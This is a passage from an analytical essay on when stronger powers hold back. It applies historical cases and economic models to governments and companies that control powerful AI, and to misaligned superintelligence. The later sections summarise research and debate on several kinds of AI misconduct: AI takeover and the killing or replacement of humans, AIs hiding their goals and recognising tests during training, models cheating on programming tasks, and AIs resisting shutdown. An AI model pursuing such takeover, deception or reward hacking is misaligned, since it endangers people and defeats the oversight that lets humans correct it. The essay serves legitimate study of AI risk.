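Two conditions appear in nearly every case of restraint. The harsher course promised little or doubtful gain in all of them except the slave trade, and the people who chose restraint could control those who might have done the harm. Truman kept the bombs out of military hands, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. By contrast, Georgia ignored the Supreme Court, and Berlin's order to stop the extermination of the Herero came after most of the killing.

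Leverage, outside pressure, a stake in the weaker side's survival and moral belief all help, but each of the first three was absent from some cases in which the stronger side held back. Leverage has the best record where the stronger side stood to gain from doing harm. Moral belief had the most effect when the people who held it ran the government or could decide who did.

Several conditions failed to produce restraint when little else supported them. Elected governments expelled the Cherokees and fought to keep Indonesia and Algeria. Heavy publicity did not save the Cherokees' land or stop the port on Great Nicobar. A treaty did not protect Guatemala, and the colony's need for workers did not protect the Herero.

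This ranking rests on fifteen cases involving only seven powers, and five of the cases involve the United States. Even if each condition apart from capability were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, more than twice the number of cases. Spruyt (1997), in *The End of Empires*, warns that such a small set cannot show which of several causes produced an outcome. The cases are also all well documented, which makes them subject to survivorship bias. Kaufmann and Pape chose British abolition because it was the most expensive moral campaign they could find, so its cost is closer to a historical maximum than to what a strong power will normally accept.

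## States and companies that control powerful AI

In most historical cases of restraint, the stronger side had little to gain from doing harm, and its leaders controlled the people who could have done it. Either condition could fail for the controller of a powerful AI system, meaning the government, company or person that decides how the system is used. A controller with a decisive strategic advantage would also have little to fear from anyone else, so leverage and outside pressure would protect weaker parties much less than they have in the past. Their protection would depend mostly on the controller's own interests, beliefs and institutions, and on any arrangements it had accepted before it became so strong.

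### Whether anyone could gain a decisive advantage

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the argument that advanced AI could give one country such an advantage. The leader would use its AI to invent new weapons and cyberattacks, some of which might disable a rival's means of retaliation. Past a certain point, it could keep its lead indefinitely. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, if AI suddenly began to improve very fast.

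The best closed AI models on sale are about three to four months ahead of the best models that anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the strongest downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average lag since January at four months. Developers may have better models that they have not released, and a general test score is poor evidence of military strength. But the United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union did and could not turn it into dominance, so a three-month lead would bring dominance only if AI advanced far faster than weapons did in the 1940s.

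Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that even a large lead in AI would let one country dominate a nuclear-armed rival. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they said an attacker could escape retaliation by destroying all the rival's weapons at once, cutting off its leaders from the forces that would launch them, or shooting down whatever those forces launched. AI might help with each. But missile submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, a single one can carry up to 200 warheads, and nobody can rehearse the attack. British submarines also carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may order a nuclear response, so killing the government would not necessarily prevent one.

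*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models how fear of retaliation affects the decision to strike first. A first strike succeeds with probability π, winning a prize worth V, and brings damage D if it fails. Ignoring the cost of the attack itself, striking is worthwhile only if πV is greater than (1 − π)D. At a 50 percent chance of success, the prize must be worth more than the damage. At 90 percent, it must be worth more than a ninth of the damage, which is still a large amount if failure means nuclear war. The paper then assumes that the loser of an AI race could not strike back, so fear of retaliation would give nobody a reason to wait. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right about submarines, that assumption is wrong for the largest powers.

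*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues instead that a large enough lead could let one country disarm another. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this might become possible for a time if AI improved faster than rivals could adapt. The rival might not notice that it had become vulnerable, for example if AI found its submarines in data its opponent was already collecting. Experts also disagree about how complete a disarming strike would have to be. Most academics think it would be intolerable for even a tenth of a large arsenal to get through, but American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty.

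An advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact is more likely than one that overturns it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the first "subnuclear dominance", which would still let a country subdue others, and the second a "strategic monopoly". Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nuclear deterrence protects the rest only if a nuclear ally is willing to risk its own cities for them.

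### Limits of the nuclear analogy

Winter-Levy cites the American nuclear monopoly as evidence that a country may not use an advantage it has. The point is fair but limited, because the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage then. It had few bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe. Nobody has yet had the kind of advantage people worry AI could give, at least not over the whole world.

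Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, describes other differences between AI and the atomic bomb in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. In 1949 British and American aircraft collected radioactive traces of the Soviet test, and even then some senior officials did not want to believe it. Rehman expects no similar evidence to reveal the first superintelligence, which even its developers might take time to recognize. The bomb also changed world politics almost at once, while broadly useful technologies such as electricity took decades to spread. Private companies lead AI development, and they might refuse to share the technology with their government or might provoke a foreign one. A sufficiently advanced AI system could also have aims of its own, which a bomb could not.

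*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars mostly avoid calling competition over AI an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon. AI's many uses make restraint harder in one respect. Truman could leave the bombs with a civilian agency and lose only speed in a war, but a government that put its best AI out of reach would also lose its use in medicine, industry and administration.

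The unclear threshold affects rivals too. In 1950, American officials expected to be in serious danger by 1954. A government that is behind in AI may not know whether it has five years or has already lost its chance, so it could attack too early out of fear or be wrongly reassured.

### Promises from a country that expects to dominate

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to end their existence as independent countries. They call such an act "trampling". They argue that reassuring rivals is in America's own interest because a frightened rival might start a preventive war. Private companies lead in AI, but they focus on the US government because it would probably obtain the most dangerous capabilities from these companies, and because foreign governments may assume that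 it already controls the companies.

They identify two reasons such a promise is hard to believe. The power-shift problem is that the promise has to hold after the country has become much stronger, when penalties that look large today may seem trivial. The type-shift problem is that the country's intentions may change, either because new leaders replace the ones who made the promise or because the same leaders become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. The Cherokees experienced both problems when the United States grew strong enough that it no longer needed peace with them and then elected Andrew Jackson.

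Patell and Guest compare five ways a country could make its promise believable. In four of them, the country would accept a different kind of cost. The fifth would remove its option to trample others.

| Method | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The country pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that leaders would be ashamed to break | A dominant country may not care about its reputation |
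| Sunk costs | It pays now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilizing troops | An aggressive country would pay too |
| Installment costs | It pays later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a military base abroad | An aggressive country would pay too |
| Reducible costs | It pays now and recovers the money by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds | The sum may be too small, or the country may seize it back |
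| Foreclosure guarantees | It makes trampling impossible, or nearly so | AI systems that cannot or will not help | Rivals may be unable to check |

The examples of sunk and installment costs come from studies of how countries show that they are ready to fight, but such costs work badly for showing restraint. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 500 from dominating its rivals. If it spends 50 now to look peaceful, it can't recover that money whatever it does later, so it will still take the 500. Requiring it to spend more does not help, because an aggressive government has more to gain from being left alone than a peaceful one does, so any sum large enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the peaceful one.

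A penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least 500 to stop the aggressive government, since a penalty of 50 would still leave it with a gain of 450. A penalty of 500 would stop both kinds of government, so the rival would not need to know which kind it was dealing with. This is the most useful result in Patell and Guest's mathematics, but it is discouraging because ordinary damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large. The institutions Ikenberry describes limited the United States because it would continue to need its allies, whereas a country with a decisive strategic advantage might not need any.

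Reducible costs could be larger. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. American planners in 1946 wanted to spread atomic plants among several countries for a similar reason. If the United States turned aggressive, it might be able to retake the chips by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

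Foreclosure guarantees would be the strongest method if they worked. The United States might build AI systems that could not design superweapons, or that would refuse to design them for anyone, including the president. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that the systems they knew about were safe and that no secret ones existed, which might mean tracking most of the computing power in the country. Even a system that obeyed its limits could make a seemingly harmless discovery that people then turned into a weapon, or help build a successor without those limits.

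Patell and Guest say the United States seems very unlikely to accept the most drastic of these measures today, and that it is far from obvious that the country should. They put more hope in combining weaker measures, such as regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of caution, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how an AI system should behave.

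### How much trust a rival needs

These weaker measures may be enough because a rival does not have to trust the United States completely. Suppose a rival government values a peaceful future at 100, its own destruction at zero and a war now at 40. It believes that the United States will destroy it with probability q if it waits. Waiting is then worth 100(1 − q), so the rival prefers war only when q is above 0.6.

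If q is 0.7, waiting is worth only 30, so the rival attacks. If American measures bring q down to 0.5, the rival still thinks its destruction is as likely as not, but waiting is now worth 50, which is better than war, so it holds back. The figures are invented, but the rule matches the one Patell and Guest derive in their model.

The fear behind q rests on three beliefs: that AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, and that it would use that advantage to trample the rival. If the rival gives each belief a 90 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, q is about 0.73 and the rival attacks. At 80 percent each, q is about 0.51 and the rival waits. Only the third belief is about American intentions. A rival with well-hidden submarines, or with AI that is only three months behind, has reason to doubt the first two whatever it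 thinks of the president.

By the same arithmetic, this kind of peace could be fragile. A rival at 0.5 is not far from war, and a belligerent new president or an alarming breakthrough could move it past 0.6 within weeks. Patell and Guest note, as a consolation, that the reassurance may not have to last forever. If the rival expects to catch up in a few years, it needs confidence only for that long.

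### Sabotage or mutual restraint

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think countries should rely on deterrence rather than reassurance, with each threatening to wreck any rival AI project that comes too close to achieving dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argue that it already roughly describes the position of the United States and China. A worried government could begin by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its training, openly attack its computers, bomb its data centres and finally threaten other targets. Burying a large data centre would take several times as long as building an ordinary one and would not stop hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped.

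In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr makes several objections to a policy of mutual sabotage. Without nuclear weapons, he argues, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Spies probably could not tell either country when to strike, since progress towards superintelligence has no obvious threshold. A country that reached superintelligence first could also block the attack. His most persuasive objection is that nuclear deterrence in the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas a policy of sabotage depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

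In the numerical example, if a rival could damage a data centre secretly and probably escape punishment, attacking might be worth 70 to it instead of 40, and it would attack whenever q was above 0.3. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage would count this as a success, because the threat should discourage anyone from making a bid for dominance. But a country can push q above 0.3 by accident, for instance with a large project that has purely commercial aims. To reduce that danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, clear warnings about what would provoke each kind of attack, and data centres far from cities.

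Mazarr proposes that the United States and China instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States use new capabilities with restraint so that it does not seem bent on subjugating others. He would support this with better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. By this he means dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure, strengthening cyber defences and preparing society to cope with attacks. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country could gain complete control at any single moment.

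If he is wrong about the pace, most of his plan would come too late. He also admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. Each part of the plan can look threatening to the other side, since investing to keep up is hard to tell apart from investing to get ahead.

Mazarr proposes hiding and hardening data centres so that nobody is tempted to attack them, while Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree to leave them exposed. In the past, leverage protected weaker parties best when the stronger side had a motive to harm them, and exposed data centres would give a country that is behind in AI some leverage. But it would have to use that leverage before it knew whether the leader meant any harm, whereas commanders of nuclear submarines can wait until an attack has happened.

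### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Most of the harm in the historical cases depended on thousands of people cooperating, and some of them refused. French conscripts disobeyed the generals who seized Algiers in 1961, and Soviet commanders would not storm the Russian parliament in 1991. Attlee gave up India partly because British soldiers might not have been willing to hold it by force.

Even dictators now depend on soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out policy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do that work, a few people could seize and keep power without persuading many others to go along. The plotters might also build systems that secretly obeyed them, or keep for themselves AI that was better than any human expert at strategy, persuasion and hacking. According to a summary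 of *AI-enabled coups*, heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to try, and it could happen in an established democracy.

Replacing soldiers with machines would also make it cheaper to occupy another country. France left Algeria and the Netherlands left Indonesia partly because of the cost of keeping enough troops there. A government with enough machines to guard every road and village might never face that cost. If machines also did the work, the government would have less reason to keep the inhabitants alive and productive.

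Human disobedience did not always protect the weak. French generals rebelled against de Gaulle to keep Algeria, and in 1989 soldiers in Tbilisi went against Gorbachev's stated wishes and killed demonstrators. A perfectly obedient force would not have rebelled against de Gaulle, but it would have obeyed the generals if they had controlled it. Much would therefore depend on who could give it orders and whether any order was forbidden.

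Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers set and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several groups. They want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier, so that no single company could corrupt all of it. These measures would keep several people in a position to refuse to take part in misuse. But sharing powerful systems more widely also makes it harder to keep them from criminals and hostile states.

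### Checks on companies and governments today

For now, companies control the most capable AI, and the law gives them wide freedom to decide who controls the company. Anthropic published its plan for becoming a publicly traded company in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company will have five classes of stock and sell only one to the public. The seven founders, acting through a joint company, will have 50.1 percent of the vote on most questions. According to a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), public shareholders may have little practical influence.

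The main exception is that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), adds that the trust chose four of the seven directors before the share sale, with one of those seats empty, and that the agreement governing the trust is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell exactly how hard it would be to change or dissolve the trust.

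This structure makes it difficult for investors to force the company to take risks for profit. If the founders and trustees believe in restraint, they are well placed to act on that belief, and moral belief has had the most effect when the people who held it were in charge. But the structure protects much less against the type-shift problem. If the founders changed their minds about restraint, only the trust could easily stop them from inside the company, and we have no example of it trying to.

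An AI company's voting rules do not bind its government. Rehman points out in the Modern War Institute essay that in a war with China, the United States could use emergency powers to compel AI companies to support its military. Checks inside a company would therefore do little to reassure a foreign government that fears the American president more than any company. To reassure such a government, Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force. The president must normally tell congressional committees about a covert operation before it begins, but exceptions in the law could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. The coups in Iran and Guatemala show that a government may help overthrow another when no outside body knows in time to object. An attack with AI-designed weapons might also be over within hours and involve no American troops, so a law that defined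 war by the length of the fighting or the presence of soldiers might not cover it. Members of Congress introduced bills to strengthen its war powers in 2014, 2021 and 2023, but none passed.

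## AI systems that are stronger than people

A government or company that controls powerful AI is made up of people, so it has some stake in keeping at least those people alive, but an AI system acting on its own goals might not. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and many fear that a misaligned superintelligence would take whatever it could use. Others reply that strong parties have often done better by leaving weak ones alive and productive, and that an AI could reach the same conclusion.

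### Thompson's model

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives human welfare no weight. The AI needs zinc, which people own. Thompson first assumes that people can defend themselves fairly well, then makes them weaker step by step.

**Sanctions.** At first, governments can still punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity or computing power. Trading for the zinc is worth E to the AI. Stealing it is worth more, S, if nobody responds, but brings a loss of P if people punish the theft. Punishing the AI would harm people by C, and the theft would harm them by H, so they will punish it only if C < H. The AI can predict this, so it trades when C < H and steals when C > H, even if people threaten to punish it.

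**Competition.** Next, the AI becomes too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other territories, and people can move some of their production there. If the AI steals everything, it gets S now and a much smaller amount, s, in each later year, because people leave. It can instead skim a moderate amount, T, every year and leave them enough to make staying worthwhile. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it puts today on receiving 1 next year. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ), so the AI skims when

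δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what the AI would gain this year by stealing instead of skimming, and the left side is the discounted value of the output it would lose. A patient AI, with δ close to 1, is more likely to skim.

**Encompassing interest.** Thompson then considers a case without rival AIs, where people have nowhere else to go. They still produce less after losing everything, because they have little reason to make more zinc. The same formula applies, with a tax in place of skimming. Thompson expects the AI to be patient enough to tax, since software has no natural lifespan. It might also commit to a fixed tax rate to encourage investment.

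**Trade on credit.** In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. Thompson adapts Peter Leeson's work on how people in west central Africa traded with bandits before colonial rule. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance for zinc that people have not yet produced. Paying is worth βE, where β discounts for the wait, and ignoring people to work on something else is worth I, so the AI pays when β ≥ I/E.

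On this account, the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot credibly threaten to punish the AI, they cannot escape it, and the AI is impatient.

The credit argument is the weakest of the four because it assumes that the AI cannot force people to work, and an AI much stronger than people probably could. Thompson discusses enslavement separately and argues that a patient slave-owner would feed, educate and care for its workers if this raised their output. However, the German army in South West Africa let nearly half of its prisoners die even though it wanted their labour.

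### When replacing people pays better

An invented example shows what the model leaves out. Suppose an AI can tax people 40 a year, starting now, and has a discount factor of 0.9. It values those taxes at 40/(1 − 0.9), or 400. Seizing everything would bring 300 once, so the AI prefers to tax. Thompson's formula gives the same result, because 0.9 × 300 is 270, slightly more than the extra 260 (300 − 40) that the AI would gain this year by seizing everything instead of taxing.

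Now suppose the AI could remove the people and earn 60 a year by using their land, energy and materials itself. That income stream is worth 600, so taxing the people is no longer the better choice for the AI.

| Discount factor | Tax people, 40 a year | Seize everything once | Replace people, 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 267 | 300 | 400 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 300 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 300 | 6,000 |

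A more patient AI has less reason to seize what people have all at once, but more reason to replace them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the AI would accept a loss of up to 200 to remove people and rebuild. With 0.99, it would accept a loss of up to 2,000. Replacement value was also the best single predictor of how states treated peoples who could neither resist nor bargain.

Thompson argues that an AI that needs nothing from people would have little reason to steal from them, and that if its activities harmed them as a side effect, they could pay it to stop. But an AI with no use for human labour might still want the land under a city. And if nobody could punish it, it could take the payment and continue the harmful activity.

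His main reason for expecting an AI to value human work is comparative advantage. Even if the AI could make zinc more efficiently than people, its computers might be better used on harder problems. It could therefore gain by trading with people who are already there, but their work may still be worth less than the resources they live on. If a worker makes zinc worth 5 a year using land and energy with which the AI could produce goods worth 20, the AI does better without the worker.

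Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, compare people to horses. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the book's website, they write that the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910, even though horses remained useful for some farm work. Many of the surviving horses had owners who were fond of them. They think the population would have fallen further if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper and more fun to ride.

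The comparison with horses is a good reply to arguments that rely on people staying useful. But people can own property and sign contracts, which horses could not, and some writers think these abilities would protect people.

### Whether AIs would respect property

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues for giving AIs legal freedoms. An AI that fears shutdown or modification has a reason to hide its goals. If the law let it pursue them openly, he argues, it would have a reason to bargain with people and stay within the rules. Salib and Goldstein (2026) offer a related argument for letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People and AIs could then make many small trades, and the value of future trade would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

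Salib and Goldstein assume that AIs will still want to hire people, but Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* does not. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, imagines people living off land and shares while AIs do all the work. He compares these people to Alaskans. The other 49 American states could amend the Constitution and divide up Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing. AIs would have a similar fear, because each generation would expect a better one to make it obsolete. If they dispossessed people for being useless, later AIs could do the same to them.

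Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), doubted that AIs would identify with people in this way. He argued that Alaskans do useful work and resemble other Americans, whereas people who produced nothing would be easy to single out. He added that AIs might be able to upgrade themselves and never become obsolete. Assadi replied that people might then find ways to upgrade themselves too.

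Filan also worried that each breach of property rights would make the next more likely. He supposed, for illustration, that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property. If 100 AIs decided independently, the chance that at least one would do it would be about 39 percent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" but thought other AIs might stop the offender to protect the system.

Assadi argues that conquerors have rarely taken everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands under British rule. He considers Cherokee removal a mistake even from a selfish American point of view, because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises. Tasmania is the clearest case he knows where total expropriation benefited the conquerors. British settlers there in the nineteenth century met a people with very little technology who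 had never shared a legal system with them.

The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi than he acknowledges, because they were already part of the legal system that failed them. Removal also did little to make white Georgians fear for their own property. They rushed to enter the land lottery, which they would hardly have done if they had expected the state to take back the land they won. White Americans kept secure property rights for themselves while denying them to another group, and AIs might do the same to people.

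Writers who are more worried about AI often cite the Spanish conquests. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses them to argue that a small group with fairly modest advantages can quickly take over a much larger society. Hernán Cortés recruited peoples who resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor just after a civil war, when disease had already weakened the empire. Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian. The conquests suggest that an AI would not have to be stronger than all of humanity at the start, because it could exploit human divisions. The conquests are a poorer guide to what an AI would do after winning, because the Spanish needed the people they conquered to work the farms and mines.

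Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI overtakes everyone else, since it would have no other property owners to worry about. This could happen if AI systems improved their own software faster and faster. Such acceleration requires the efficiency of AI software to double more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles. Assadi puts its probability at 5 to 10 percent, but calls the data behind such estimates extremely noisy.

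### Whether slight concern would be enough

An AI that gained nothing from people might still spare them if it cared about them a little. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI that did not care about people at all would kill everyone, because it could burn plants and animals for fuel, or leave the Earth to freeze while it harvested the sun's energy. He adds that it would want to stop people from building a second superintelligence that might threaten it.

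Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that Soares should estimate how much the AI would gain. He guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Most of this would come from expanding sooner, since keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they hardly care about. Even a very weak preference for or against human survival would therefore matter more to the AI than the gain in resources.

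In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt roughly estimates how many people would die if AIs took over. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not save most people from the effects of industrial growth. Together these leave about a 70 percent chance that the motive exists and is enough. After including other causes of death, he expects about half of all people to die in a takeover, on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

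Slight concern for people might not be enough to restrain an impatient AI, which would count a month's delay as a serious loss. Such concern would also do little to prevent killing during the takeover, when people could still get in the way. Levin expects people to fight back, and therefore thinks either few deaths or complete extinction is more likely than anything in between.

War between AIs is another danger. Christiano considers it the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI that moved a few days faster than its rivals could win a much larger share of the resources. In Thompson's model, rivalry between AIs protects people, since each AI wants to keep its producers from leaving. That protection would last only while people produced something worth competing for. After that, an AI that slowed down to protect people would risk losing to a rival that didn't.

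Soares's main reply to Christiano is that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as making it share human values in full. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Yudkowsky argue that the AI would also have to care in the right way. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including the first one anyone makes for humanity's destruction. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. An AI that wanted to preserve people might still alter them to suit its other preferences, just as some conservationists might remove painful parasites from nature if they could.

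India's treatment of the Sentinelese partly supports both sides. Modest concern has been enough to protect them because their island is worth so little, but the officials who once brought them gifts could also have brought a fatal disease. Those officials underestimated the danger, and a superintelligence presumably would not. Yudkowsky and Soares worry instead about an AI that understands exactly what people want but prefers something slightly different.

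Sparing people would take few resources, which is a good reason to doubt that extinction would be certain after a takeover. It gives much less reason to expect that the survivors would live well. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep humans alive in a shelter.

### Training an AI to hold back

Unlike the Melians and the Cherokees, AI developers can try to shape the stronger party's values before it becomes stronger. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence might well cause human extinction, but thinks developers could design it to be humble, cautious and multilateral.

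OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's AI models should behave. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Owning Galaxies* says it forbids models from aiming to preserve themselves, evade shutdown, or accumulate computing power and other resources. The commenter thinks this conflicts with OpenAI's plan to build automated AI researchers, which would have to pursue goals over long projects. The commenter also expects models to follow the Model Spec less closely in situations very different from their training.

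Others in the same discussion disagree about whether this kind of training would carry over to superintelligence. One thinks it might, because developers already train models to follow written instructions much like those for a good remote worker, and he doubts they will have time to change the method before superintelligence arrives. Another replies that models still cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they have not really absorbed the rules. A third says the training rewarded the cheating, and cites results in which different training prompts significantly reduced it. If so, developers could fix that fault, but they would also have to find every other case where they reward something they did not intend.

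Moral beliefs restrained the strong most when the people in charge held them. A dominant AI would be in charge of everything, so people's safety could depend almost entirely on whether its training had given it moral beliefs that restrained it.

### Good behaviour by a weaker system

Developers can only test an AI before it becomes dominant. If it behaves well at that stage because it could not get away with anything else, its good behavior is not restraint. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that current models already behave humanely enough in training for some people to call them aligned. They think this is weak evidence of how an AI would behave once it was much smarter and had far more options.

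Suppose a developer has built an AI system that either would never try to seize power or would try only if it expected to succeed, and the developer does not know which. The two kinds of system behave identically until the second gets a real opportunity, so even a thousand clean tests would not change the odds between them. Tests help if the dangerous kind sometimes reveals itself by mistake. If it did so in 1 percent of tests, 300 clean results would reduce the probability that the developer had built it from 50 percent to about 5 percent. But a system that recognized the tests might never make that mistake.

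Thompson notes that advanced AIs would probably have strong reasons to hide their real goals during training, and that developers cannot yet reliably tell when or why even simple systems pursue particular subgoals. Developers might therefore discover a system's misaligned goals only once it was in use.

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes how ordinary training could accidentally produce a dangerous system. In her deliberately simplified story, a company trains an AI called Alex to be good at many tasks and to act in ways that human evaluators consider safe. Alex becomes a creative planner with a good record, and later takes part in an uprising against people.

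A weaker AI may also behave well because trying to take over is too risky. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the AI's choice is much more complicated, because it has to weigh what it would lose by failing. This is somewhat reassuring about AIs in the near future, but not about an AI that really could take over easily. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving AIs things they want when doing so takes few resources, but warns that this would stop being a reliable safeguard once AIs were vastly more powerful than humanity.

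An AI could also be sincere while weak and change later, as the United States did towards the Cherokees. Further training could change its values, and so could its own work on designing a replacement. Even if its values stayed the same, it would eventually have choices it had never faced in testing.
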